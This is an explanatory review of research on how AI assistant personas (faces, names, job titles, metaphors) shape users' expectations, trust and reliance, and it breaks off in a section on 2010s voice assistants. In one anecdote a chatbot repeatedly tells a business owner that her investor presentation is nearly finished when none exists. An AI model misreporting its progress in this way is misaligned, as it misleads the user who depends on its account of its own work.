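# Designing AI persona cues so that users' expectations match what the system can do

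## What does it mean for a persona to match what an AI system can do?

An AI assistant's persona is the character its makers give it through its face or icon, voice, name, way of talking and description of itself. People form an idea of what an assistant can do partly from these features, often before it has answered a question. That idea affects which tasks they give it and which answers they check. Research on the subject draws on psychology, robotics and human-computer interaction, and goes back at least to 1966, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple chatbot whose users credited it with an understanding it did not have. Many of the classic studies since then used weak programs or a hidden human operator posing as the program. The assistants of 2026 are much more capable, though still unreliable on some unexpected tasks, so the date of a finding matters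 a good deal.

The same language model could answer health questions under either of two personas. Persona A is a photorealistic woman in a white coat who goes by "Dr Hale" and says "I". Persona B is a plain robot icon labelled "Health assistant".

A user would probably expect Dr Hale to do roughly what a doctor does, such as ask follow-up questions about other medicines, assess a photograph of a rash expertly and have some sense of when a question lies outside her field. The same user might expect quick facts and little judgement from the robot icon. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research consistent with this, which found that people expect human-like interfaces to do better than machine-like ones at tasks suited to human intelligence.

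However, a machine label does not lower expectations for every task. In a January 2023 experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated the score of a partner, either an "AI system" or a person with a name such as Anna or Felix. On average, workers who got no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves and the named person 0.8 points above. This is indirect evidence about icons, because the experiment compared an AI with a person, not two personas of one AI. Still, it suggests that the robot icon could raise expectations for factual recall while lowering them for judgement.

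The expectation gap is the difference between how well users expect a system to do a task and how well it does it. An expectation violation is the moment a user notices that the system is better or worse than expected. A persona matches a system to the extent that it keeps the expectation gap small, which is difficult because each task has its own gap.

### Persona cues

A persona cue is any feature of an assistant's presentation from which users infer what it is and what it can do. A cue is human-like if it resembles a person. Designers can also build a non-human persona, a consistent character that appears as a robot, animal, object or abstract shape. Persona cues fall into five kinds, each with human-like and non-human versions.

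| Kind of cue | Human-like version | Non-human version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embodiment | Photorealistic face, human body | Robot body, cartoon animal, plain icon |
| Voice | Natural speech with pauses and intonation | Audibly synthetic speech, tones |
| Language | "I", reassurance, "let me think about that" | Impersonal statements, status messages |
| Name or title | "Anna", "Dr", "your adviser" | "Symptom search", a model number |
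| Movement | Nodding, eye contact, gestures | A pulsing light, a turning shape |

*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts cues into four groups (perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive) and places displays of reasoning or doubt in the cognitive group. The table puts these displays under language because chatbot users mostly meet them as words. Xiao and colleagues also treat each kind of cue as a scale. On the perceptual scale, two dots for eyes sit near the bottom and a face with anatomically accurate muscles sits near the top. Stronger cues are not always more pleasant. The uncanny valley is a proposed drop in liking for figures that are almost but not quite human.

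Names and titles get their own row because a single word can greatly raise users' expectations. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) discusses Tesla's "Autopilot", a driver-assistance system whose early version steered and braked but required the driver to stay ready to take over. One driver in China, who survived a crash, said he had believed he was buying a self-driving car. The name was probably not the only cause of that belief, since other customers reported that salespeople took their hands off the wheel during demonstrations.

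A cue is something a designer puts in, while anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human traits, such as intention, feeling or personality, to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two because users may read more or less into a cue than the designer meant. Fluent conversation alone can prompt the attribution, so removing a chatbot's face and first name does not eliminate anthropomorphism.

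### What users believe and what they do

Perceived competence is how able users think a system is, whatever its true ability. Perceived agency is how far they think it plans, decides and acts on its own. A pocket calculator scores high on competence but close to zero on agency. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, measured agency by asking participants to rate from 0 to 100 how far generative AI systems can "make plans and work towards goals" and "exercise self-control". It asked about pain and pleasure separately, because people can think a system plans without thinking it feels anything.

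Mistaken beliefs about a system's agency cause a distinct kind of harm. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in the spring of 2025. One of them, a business owner, asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. She read in several replies that the work was nearly finished, but ten hours before the meeting she learned that there was no presentation. She had believed that the chatbot was working between her messages, a mistake about its agency rather than its skill at designing slides.

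Seeming competent is also different from seeming human. Across more than 2,000 conversations between language models and 115 participants, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that competence predicted trust, usefulness and lower frustration, but not how human-like the model seemed. Experiments on the separate question of whether human-like cues raise trust have had mixed results.

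Trust is a user's belief that the system will perform well or act in the user's interest, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what users do with the output, whether they accept, check or reject it. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but a person can have one without the other. A medical student in the study by Beacock and colleagues asked a chatbot for investment advice and found out late that it had invented a key figure. The error did not make him more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice when they should.

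Overtrust means trusting a system more than its performance warrants. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is an action, and that motives such as saving time can produce it. A programmer in a hurry who pastes in code with a security hole has over-relied on the assistant, even if she would report little trust in it. Someone who thinks a chatbot is infallible and has asked it only easy questions overtrusts it but has not yet accepted a wrong answer. Some studies use the terms differently. Ullrich and colleagues, for instance, treat the decision to use a robot as a sign of trust, so their "overtrust" is partly over-reliance.

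Calibration is the degree to which trust or reliance follows the system's actual performance, task by task. It is easy to confuse with caution.

### Two personas in counts

Suppose the health assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One group of users sees persona A and another sees persona B. The numbers are invented but plausible.

| | Persona A | Persona B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 61 |
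| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 8 | 19 |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Sound decisions in all (of 100) | 80 | 73 |

A designer who looks only at over-reliance will prefer the robot icon (persona B), because its users accepted 4 fewer wrong answers. But they also accepted 11 fewer right ones. They became more reluctant to accept answers in general and hardly better at picking out the errors. The two groups score nearly the same on the usual measure of ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which separates that ability from readiness to accept. So if persona B lowers trust, that alone doesn't show that trust is better calibrated.

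Persona B may still be the right choice. Its extra caution prevents more harm than it causes if accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.75 times (11 divided by 4) as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for drug doses, but probably not for suggestions about which vegetables contain iron.

Persona A's figures are also less impressive than they look. Its users made 80 sound decisions, exactly as many as someone would make by accepting every answer without reading it. Raees and Papangelis warn that with an accurate system, plain compliance can pass for good judgement. Persona A's users also accepted 12 of the system's 20 wrong answers, even though the total number they accepted, 84, was close to the 80 that were right.

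Both groups would do better if they knew where the errors were. Suppose 25 of the 100 questions come with a photograph, and 15 of the 20 wrong answers are among those 25. Users who reject every answer about a photograph and accept all the rest will accept 70 right answers and 5 wrong ones. They will make 85 sound decisions and accept fewer wrong answers than users of either persona. To do this, they need only a correct belief about what the assistant is bad at, not medical skill.

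### Ability is a profile, not a level

The photograph example is close to how current models fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four near-identical versions, and each model answered each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The paper also applied a stricter standard, which required a model to get all 16 answers right across four tries at each of the four versions. By that measure the same five models averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%.

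The test includes only questions that at least one model in an earlier test panel had failed, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. Human raters working alone and without tools got 91% of the original questions right, but no one tested them against the 16-try standard.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models. The strict scores of three leading models show how uneven a model's profile can be, and that profiles differ between models.

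| Model | Maths and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98% | 84% | 73% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83% | 83% | 74% | 62% |

A second benchmark, *HumanSightBench* (2026), used 2,876 short questions about images and also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. Meanwhile, AI systems keep improving at what they do best. Oran Kelly and colleagues compare their results with a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and with formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow.

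In *Humanity's First Exam*, models did best on maths and algorithmic questions and worst on vision, the reverse of human raters. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, though people and models answered different sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. This is the paper's most awkward result for persona design. A human-looking expert gives users every reason to assume that a system able to follow a long proof can also count the keys on a ring, but a language model is more likely to manage the proof than the count.

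A robot icon does not suggest the right profile either. In the 2023 trivia experiment, Markelle Kelly and colleagues found that people expected an AI's performance to vary less across types of problem than another person's would. Seymour and colleagues describe a related habit from earlier research, in which people decide outright that a language model can or cannot do something. Neither expectation fits a system that answers three versions of a question correctly and fails on the fourth. Most of the stronger models' failures in *Humanity's First Exam* followed this pattern.

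The systems profiled above have no single level of competence for a persona to match. This is a problem for the most natural idea of a match. Xiao and colleagues propose that designers set the overall strength of human-like cues according to the system's competence, which is sensible advice for a chatbot that is weak at everything. But for the systems above, a face human-like enough to suit their maths results would lead users to expect too much of their vision.

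Even a single model's abilities can vary with its settings. Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which is roughly how much text the model generates before it answers. When Oran Kelly and colleagues turned it from high to low on Gemini 4 Carbon, the strict score on maths and algorithms fell from 98% to 55%, while the vision score fell only from 70% to 67%. An operator could lower this setting to save money, and the persona's name, face and voice would stay the same.

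### Expectations can also be too low

Much of the older literature is about the problem of people expecting too much of a machine. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats overestimating an AI's capability and underestimating it as separate errors, and there is now good reason to take underestimation seriously.

One cause is that the systems have improved faster than many people's impressions of them. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, on a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability". Karpathy added that many people base their view on one session with ChatGPT's free version. Someone who forms a fair opinion of a small model this way will be badly wrong about a large one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the small and fast Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 69% right on a single try and 19% by the strict measure,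 while GPT-6.2 Astra got 98% and 92%. Seymour and colleagues also cite evidence that people who see an AI's weaknesses early later underestimate it.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans still think AI does worse than people on every task the survey covered in both 2023 and 2026, including driving, financial advice and medical advice. The share who say "worse" fell by seven points for driving and five for medical advice, mostly because more people now call AI and humans about equal. The survey does not show whether the public is wrong about any given task, and some of the doubt may be well founded. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the term "capability overhang" for the broader problem of a gap between what AI systems can do and the value people get from them. OpenAI has an interest in closing that gap through more use of its products, but the gap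 can still exist.

A modest persona is therefore not necessarily safer for the health assistant. A user who already doubts that a chatbot can add up the doses of three medicines may take the robot icon as confirmation and reject a correct sum. The same user may then upload a photograph of a pill tray and accept the assistant's count of the remaining pills, because counting seems easier.

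## How do people infer ability and agency from appearance and self-description?

Someone who opens an assistant for the first time has little to judge it by except how it looks and what its makers call it. Schramm, Dufault and Young (2020), in *Warning*, describe how people who meet a robot likewise build expectations from its appearance and actions, and from loosely related experience such as films. People who notice that the robot can do less than they expected are disappointed, while those who don't notice go on trusting it with things it cannot do.

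Users infer ability in roughly three steps. A user sees a cue, such as Dr Hale's white coat, and associates it with a category, in this case doctors. The user then credits the assistant with abilities that usually go together in that category, such as recognising a rash, knowing which medicines clash and noticing that a patient sounds confused, although nothing on the screen has demonstrated them. The category need not be a profession, or even human. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, observe that people are more likely to expect speech from a humanoid robot with a mouth than from a bird-like robot with a beak.

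The third step is fairly safe with people, because human abilities build on one another. Malle, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Trust and the Discrepancy between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, use the term "expanded inferences" for making the same inference about machines. If a robot says "Hi, how are you?", the person it greets will probably assume that it can understand the answer, since a human would need that skill to hold a conversation. But the robot may have no speech recognition at all. People also infer abilities that merely tend to accompany each other in humans. They might assume that a robot that can tutor a child would also recognise that the child is choking on a toy, when it might not be able to.

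The greeting example is out of date, because voice assistants in 2026 can usually respond when someone returns their greeting. The remark by Malle and colleagues that robots had no more knowledge to share than Wikipedia is also out of date, because a language model can work through a problem that no encyclopedia covers. But people can still make the same error about a system's other abilities, such as counting objects in a photograph.

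Malle and colleagues also tentatively suggested that by the time machines could fully explain themselves, they would also have some of the other abilities people infer, and the discrepancies "would all lift at once". That hasn't happened, as current assistants produce fluent explanations but still make mistakes on simple pictures.

### Why people apply human categories to machines

Clifford Nass and colleagues developed one well-known explanation, "computers are social actors", in the early 1990s. They argued that people apply the rules of human interaction to machines out of social habit, without deciding to. *Talking body* describes early experiments in which people thought better of a computer when the researchers called it a teammate, and preferred computers that flattered them. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review that covers research on animated on-screen helpers, adds that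 people liked computers that praised other computers better than computers that praised themselves.

These findings are mostly about manners and liking, not beliefs about ability. A user who thanks a chatbot may have an accurate idea of what it can do. Malle and colleagues point out that people sometimes return a robot's greeting knowingly, to be polite or to play along. People's spontaneous reactions can also differ from what they explicitly believe about the robot's mind. So social behaviour towards an assistant is only weak evidence that the user overestimates it.

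The effect may also have narrowed. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated the original study and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may apply only to emerging technology. This is a reasonable guess, but a replication with desktop computers can't show why the effect faded.

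*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* still gives two reasons to expect people to respond socially to chatbots. Chatbots are an emerging technology, and they give more advanced social cues than a desktop computer can. If novelty causes the social responses, they should fade as people get used to chatbots, whereas responses caused by the cues should last.

Regular users may also develop habits specific to machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a proposed extension of the theory, in which people with long experience of media agents gradually replace their human scripts with "human-media" ones. They would then treat chatbots as a separate category with its own expected abilities. An experienced user who met Dr Hale might see a chatbot with a doctor's picture and expect what chatbots can usually do. A notice that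 the assistant is an AI could have a similar effect. According to *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, such a notice leaves the social cues in place but may change how people interpret them.

*Anthropomorphism of Robots* (Crowell, Deska and colleagues, 2019) describes the three-factor theory, which Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo published in 2007 to explain when people anthropomorphise and when they don't. The first factor is the knowledge that a thing brings to mind. People know most about humans, and a human-like shape or movement makes that knowledge easier to apply. The second is the need to understand and control one's surroundings, which matters most when something behaves in ways that are hard to explain. In one study, people who watched a video of two dogs were more likely to attribute human-like qualities to the less predictable dog. The third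 is the desire for connection, which leads people to look for company and sometimes to imagine it in non-human things.

Persona cues mainly affect what knowledge comes to mind. The need to understand and the desire for connection depend more on the user and the situation. The theory therefore implies that users may anthropomorphise a plain text box if they are lonely, or if they are puzzled by an assistant that answers a question correctly three times and then fails.

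Crowell and colleagues tested the theory's claims about appearance and found little support for them. They showed 99 students a video of a robot talking with a student. Some saw a Nao, a humanoid robot about 1.9 feet tall, and others saw a PeopleBot, which is about 5 feet tall and looks much less human. The script and voice were the same. The researchers told some participants that the robot acted on its own and others that a person controlled it from another room. They expected participants to anthropomorphize the Nao more than the PeopleBot, and a robot described as autonomous more than one described as remotely controlled.

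Both predictions failed. Participants ranked behavioural traits such as "active" and "energetic" as applying more to the PeopleBot, and they gave more human social qualities to the remote-controlled robot. Crowell and colleagues suggest that the Nao may have looked like a toy, and that participants may have been describing the human operator. They proposed both explanations after seeing the results, so neither has much support yet. The toy explanation would fit the three steps, though, because people who categorise the Nao as a toy will expect of it what they expect of toys, despite its human shape.

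### What bodies and faces suggest

*Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments* (Dennler, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) covers a much wider range of designs. The researchers showed pictures of 165 robots to online workers in the United States. One group of 382 named the people, animals or objects that each robot looked like. Another 803 rated their social impressions of the robots, including warmth and competence, and a further 805 rated what they expected each robot to be able to do. The researchers then sorted the robots into three groups by the most common comparisons. In the table, 0 is neutral and 1 means "slightly agree".

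| Robot resembles | Number of robots | Competence | Perceiving and interpreting | Warmth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person | 46 | 0.86 | 0.95 | −0.58 |
| An animal | 28 | 0.50 | −0.14 | −0.65 |
| A machine or object | 91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | −0.83 |

People judged machine-like robots about as competent as human-like ones, but expected the human-like robots to see, hear and interpret much better. If this carries over to assistants on a screen, it is a problem for human-looking personas, because many of the errors current models make on easy questions involve vision. People rated animal-like robots lowest on both competence and perception, and most often suggested using them as companions.

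Resemblance to things other than humans also affected expectations. People expected a robot to perceive and interpret better the more it resembled a real dog, and worse the more it resembled a real toy. Among human metaphors, "a baby" suggested less competence than "a toddler" or "a person". People seem to use what they know about the particular thing a robot resembles, as the three-step account would predict.

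Dennler and colleagues also found that robots people expected to be better at moving around and handling objects got higher ratings for perception and expressive gestures, with correlations above 0.63 for every pair of abilities. Part of the correlation may come from how engineers build robots, since a robot with arms is more likely to have a head with eyes. The result is therefore not direct evidence that people infer one ability from signs of another.

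The group differences are also modest. A robot's group accounted for about 5% of the variation in perception ratings and under 2% of the variation in competence ratings. Dennler and colleagues treat their results as estimates of what people expect before any interaction, since participants saw only pictures.

Malle and colleagues summarise research on how a robot's physical features affect the mental capacities people attribute to it. Torsos, arms and fingers lead people to infer abilities for dealing with the world, such as perceiving, learning, acting and communicating. Facial and surface features, such as eyelashes, skin and clothing, lead them to infer feelings and a moral sense, including the ability to tell right from wrong. On this view, representing an assistant only by a portrait should increase the feeling and conscience people attribute to it more than the skill.

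In *Robots with Display Screens* (2013), Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues varied only what a healthcare robot showed on its screen: a human-like face, a silver version of that face with blank eyes, or just the words "healthcare robot". Thirty people, mostly young adults, met the robot three times, and each time it entered the room and talked them through taking their blood pressure.

Participants attributed more agency (thinking, recognising emotions and communicating) and more experience (pleasure, pain and consciousness) to the robot when it had a human-like face than when it had no face. The silver face also raised both ratings compared with no face, and the two faces did not differ reliably. A face therefore increased perceived agency as well as perceived feeling, which only partly fits the division that Malle and colleagues describe. This may be partly because the agency scale included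 recognising emotions.

Eighteen of the 30 participants also liked the version with the human-like face best. But the face did not make the robot seem more trustworthy. Trustworthiness ratings averaged 2.57 out of 3 with the human-like face, 2.63 with the silver face and 2.70 with no face. These scores were so close to the maximum that the scale had little room to show an increase. One participant found the faceless robot "in some ways more honest".

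The participants knew the study was about which robot people preferred, and each saw all three versions. This would have drawn attention to the faces, so the effect may be smaller for someone who meets only one version. Still, the robot did the same job each time, and changing the picture was enough to change how much mind people thought it had.

### What a job title suggests

A job title can lead users to categorize a system even without a picture, and companies have a lot of freedom in choosing that title. Yanit (2025), in *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?*, gives the example of two companies whose therapy chatbots have nearly identical functions, though one markets its chatbot as a "coach" and the other as a "psychologist".

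Yanit ran three experiments in which participants read a description of an AI service and rated how willing they would be to use it, from 1 to 7. Within each experiment, the descriptions differed only in the title.

| Titles compared | Participants | Willingness with "assistant" title | Willingness with higher title |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task assistant, task manager | 307 | 5.14 | 5.46 |
| Teaching assistant, teacher | 300 | 5.22 | 5.54 |
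| Credit assistant, credit analyst | 308 | 5.02 | 4.63 |

The "manager" and "teacher" titles made the AI seem more human-like, and participants who saw it as more human-like also tended to see it as more competent. For credit advice, however, the higher title made the AI seem less human-like and made people less willing to use it. Yanit attributes this reversal to the high stakes of credit management, which people in a separate test had rated as the most critical of the tasks. In Yanit's view, people under pressure look for a helper and feel threatened by a machine that outranks them.

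That could be right, but no experiment varied the stakes while keeping the task the same. The credit study also used different titles, a different product and no image. "Analyst" raised the AI's perceived status by only 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.4 for "manager". All three differences in willingness were small and only just statistically significant. Nobody used the AI, so the results concern only first impressions.

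The evidence that titles change perceived competence is also indirect. Yanit estimated how titles affect perceived human-likeness and, through it, perceived competence, but participants rated both in the same questionnaire. People who liked the description may have rated both highly for that reason.

Yanit concludes that developers may benefit more from cheap measures such as role titles than from spending large sums to make their AI seem more technically capable, but warns that such titles could mislead people into trusting a system that makes things up. This risk matters more than the savings when an assistant gives medical or financial advice.

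### Can a designer simply tell people what a system can do?

Giving software a title to make it seem more capable conflicts with honest design, a principle of the German designer Dieter Rams that Malle and colleagues endorse. An honest design does not make a product seem "more innovative, powerful or valuable than it really is". By this standard, a robot with social cues but no matching abilities is misleading at best, and deceptive if its makers intend the mismatch, for example to sell the robot.

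Malle and colleagues doubt that telling users what a system can and cannot do will be enough to correct their expectations. People don't read manuals, and even a statement at the first meeting may fail because eyes, speech and self-propelled movement trigger inferences that people have long practised on other humans. In one study they cite, people took the visual perspective of a very human-like robot even when the researchers told them it was a wax figure.

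This shows that a quick, automatic reaction can persist after a correction, but not that considered beliefs about ability would. Malle and colleagues describe the question as testable. They also allow that a robot can correct unrealistic expectations by saying it can't do a particular thing.

One recommended approach is restrained design, which means leaving out signals that overpromise and giving the machine a limited role. The Roomba vacuum cleaner is an example. Its owners' expectations were mostly about cleaning, and they could check these by using it. Pepper, a humanoid robot, by contrast had arms, hands and a head that seemed to follow people, and its marketing mentioned an "emotional engine", although at the time it had no internal model of emotion. Restrained design is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which has no single job for users to check.

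Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested whether people take in information about abilities when no human-like face competes with it. In July 2026, 270 Reddit users in the United States viewed a discussion about COVID-19 vaccines with an "AI Assistant" panel on the page. The panel gave some participants only a summary and others topic tags, a summary and a fact-check. It also displayed the number of functions. About half of each group saw a short rationale headed "Why this analysis". The researchers had prepared all the text in advance, so everyone in the same condition saw the same thing.

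Showing three functions made the assistant seem broader, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Perceived intelligence differed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation between the groups, and this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for 12 tests. The display had no reliable effect on how human-like or trustworthy the assistant seemed.

The rationale had even less effect. Three quarters of the people who received it reported seeing it, but its estimated effect on perceived intelligence was close to zero. A study of this size can't rule out small effects, but large ones are unlikely. Malle and colleagues had worried that people would infer other sophisticated abilities from a robot's ability to explain itself, but one brief, prepared rationale did not have that effect here.

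Participants who thought the assistant had many functions also tended to think it was intelligent, with a standardised coefficient of 0.60. If that link were entirely causal, the three-function display would have raised perceived intelligence by nearly half a standard deviation, about twice the difference Mao and colleagues found. The estimates are imprecise, but some of the link probably reflects a generally good or bad impression of the assistant. This is also a reason to be cautious about Yanit's chain from human-likeness to competence.

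Perceived intelligence was also associated with all three aspects of trust in the study: ability (0.65), integrity (0.49) and benevolence, the belief that the assistant has the user's interests in mind (0.36). Seeing the assistant as person-like was additionally associated only with benevolence (0.34). If this pattern is causal, a designer who adds a friendly face to make an assistant seem skilled may mostly make it seem caring. The study can't show whether a face would have this effect, because every participant saw the same plain panel and few thought it person-like.

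The results are fairly encouraging for cues meant to inform. Users took in what the display showed and did not inflate their view of everything else by much. But a designer may then have to communicate each fact separately. If the health assistant lists "medicine questions" and "photo checks", users will learn that it accepts photographs but not that it is worse at them. A useful notice would have to name the weakness, for example by warning that the assistant often miscounts pills. Mao and colleagues did not test such a notice. They also did not place capability information next to a human-like persona, which is the case that Malle and colleagues worry about.

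In an exploratory analysis, Mao and colleagues also found that participants who scored higher on a 17-question test of AI knowledge responded more strongly to the number of functions displayed. The estimated effect on perceived breadth was about five times as large for someone one standard deviation above the average score as for someone one standard deviation below it. The sample was fairly knowledgeable, with an average of 13.5 correct answers, and the result needs confirmation in a new sample. If it holds up, displays of this kind will be least informative for users who know little about AI.

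## What happens when an assistant does not perform as its persona promised?

Users eventually compare what an assistant does with what its persona led them to expect. If an assistant called Dr Hale, pictured in a white coat, gives a vague answer about a rash, a user who expected a doctor's judgement may think it worse than the same answer from an assistant with a robot icon. But the white coat could also make the vague answer seem prudent. Psychological theories predict both reactions, and experiments with chatbots and robots have found more evidence for disappointment.

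### Expectancy violations theory

The communication researcher Judee Burgoon introduced expectancy violations theory in 1978 to explain how people react when others behave unexpectedly, for instance by standing too close. EBSCO's *Expectancy Violations Theory* lists three core concepts: expectancy, violation valence and communicator reward valence.

A First Look, a website for students of communication theory, defines an expectancy as what people think will happen "rather than what they desire". A patient who hopes a chatbot will help but predicts that it won't has a low expectancy. Violation valence is the positive or negative value people place on unexpected behaviour, whoever does it. Communicator reward valence covers the good and bad qualities the other party brings to the encounter, plus that party's power to reward or punish later.

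People can usually tell from the context whether a violation of their expectations is good or bad. When they can't, according to A First Look, they go by how rewarding they find the other party. For a health assistant, miscounting pills is clearly a negative violation, and spotting a dangerous combination of medicines nobody asked about is clearly a positive one. An unprompted question about how much the user drinks could seem attentive or intrusive, but a user who has found the assistant helpful will probably take it well.

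The theory is about people, so applying it to chatbots assumes that users judge machines in a similar way. Still, its idea that surprises can be good is useful for persona design, because an assistant might make a better impression by beating low expectations than by meeting high ones.

### Assimilation and contrast

Whether low expectations help depends on how they affect people's judgement of the experience. That judgement can move towards what people expected, which is called assimilation, or away from it, which is called contrast. The terms go back to a 1958 paper by Muzafer Sherif, Daniel Taub and Carl Hovland.

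A simple formula covers both cases. Let P be the rating that an assistant's performance would get from someone with no prior expectation, and E the rating that a particular user expects to give. The user's actual rating is then

R = P + k(E − P),

where k is positive under assimilation and negative under contrast. Suppose P is 3 out of 5. With k at 0.5, a user who expected a 5 gives a 4, and a user who expected a 1 gives a 2. With k at −0.5, the user who expected a 5 gives a 2 and the one who expected a 1 gives a 4. A company that wants high ratings should therefore promise a lot if people assimilate, and very little if they contrast.

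### A travel bot modelled on a toddler

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested these predictions by changing one line of an assistant's description while keeping its behaviour constant. An earlier study cited in the paper had already found some evidence for assimilation, as people who read a positive review of a system before using it rated it higher than people who read a negative one.

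Online workers in the United States planned a holiday with a travel bot, choosing a hotel and flights from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris. Most of them first read a metaphor, which described the bot as "modeled after" one of four characters:

| | High competence | Low competence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High warmth | Trained professional travel assistant | Toddler |
| Low warmth | Shrewd travel executive | Inexperienced teenager |

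A control group read no metaphor. The "bot" was really one of five customer-support professionals, who typed answers from a database of flights and hotels. These operators did not know which metaphor a participant had seen. The researchers had trained them to keep a neutral tone and to say so when the database had no answer. Khadpe and colleagues excluded 13 people who suspected they were chatting with a human, and analysed the responses of 140.

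The table shows average ratings on five-point scales. The last row comes from a separate group of 80 people who read a description but never used the bot. The final column gives the share of the variation in ratings that the metaphor's competence accounted for.

| Rating | Low-competence metaphor | High-competence metaphor | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected usability before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 | 12% |
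| Usability after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 | 6% |
| Intention to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 | 12% |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 | 19% |
| Interest in trying it (non-users) | 1.50 | 2.95 | 34% |

For competence, these results fit a contrast effect. People expected less of the bots described as a toddler or a teenager, then liked them better than those described as a professional or an executive, although the operators had behaved the same way. But low-competence metaphors also made people less interested in trying the bot. Interest fell by 1.45 points, more than the 0.83-point gain in intention to keep using it, although the two questions are not strictly comparable.

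On average, the bot exceeded people's expectations even when the metaphor suggested high competence. Usability ratings rose over the conversation from 3.10 to 3.58 for the high-competence metaphors and from 2.41 to 4.02 for the low-competence ones. Participants seem to have rated the bot higher the more it exceeded their expectations. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving of mistakes by a system they expect to be competent. That may be true, but the study did not vary how many mistakes the bot made.

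A follow-up study with another 120 people tested a finer range of metaphors. Intention to keep using the bot averaged 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. It fell as the metaphor's competence rose, but only the toddler differed reliably from any of the others.

Willingness to cooperate fit the contrast explanation less well. The toddler again scored highest, at 4.50, but a "middle schooler" scored lowest, at 3.52, below the professional at 3.87. If contrast explained the whole effect, the middle schooler should have come second. With 20 people per metaphor, this could be chance. Part of the effect could also be specific to toddlers, perhaps because people find the idea of a toddler booking flights funny.

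People who read a metaphor that presented the bot as warm were more willing to cooperate with it afterwards (4.23 versus 3.85), though warmth explained only 5% of the variation. They also wrote more (101 words versus 82) and chatted for about four minutes longer. Warmth made non-users somewhat more interested in trying the bot, but it had no reliable effect on how usable people found it or whether they wanted to keep using it.

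Khadpe and colleagues read the result for cooperation as partial support for assimilation. The support is only partial because the warm metaphors made people friendlier towards the bot without making them rate it much warmer (3.64, compared with 3.50 for the cold metaphors).

Khadpe and colleagues advise designers to choose a warm metaphor in every case. To attract users without disappointing them, a designer could advertise a competent persona and lower expectations once the conversation starts, for example by having the "professional" introduce itself as a trainee. This idea is sensible, but they did not test it. They also compared the descriptions of five real chatbots with how the public received them. Microsoft's Xiaoice, presented as an "empathetic" listener, kept its users, while Microsoft withdrew the colder Tay within 16 hours because it attracted trolls. They caution that metaphors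 alone can't explain these outcomes, and five chatbots that differed in many other ways are weak evidence.

The hidden operators made the bot far more capable than real chatbots were in 2020, so in one respect this study is more relevant to 2026 than most work of its age. But the operators also failed as people do, by saying when they didn't know something, whereas a language model may invent a flight.

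### What disappointed users do

Voice assistants of the 2010s fell short of what people expected. For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of Apple's Siri, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana between November 2014 and February 2015. Almost all had started by playing with the assistant, often by looking for its built-in jokes. The jokes drew people in, but they also suggested a grasp of conversation that the assistants didn't have. One user, Denise, found that hers often failed to understand her, although "she nailed the jokes".

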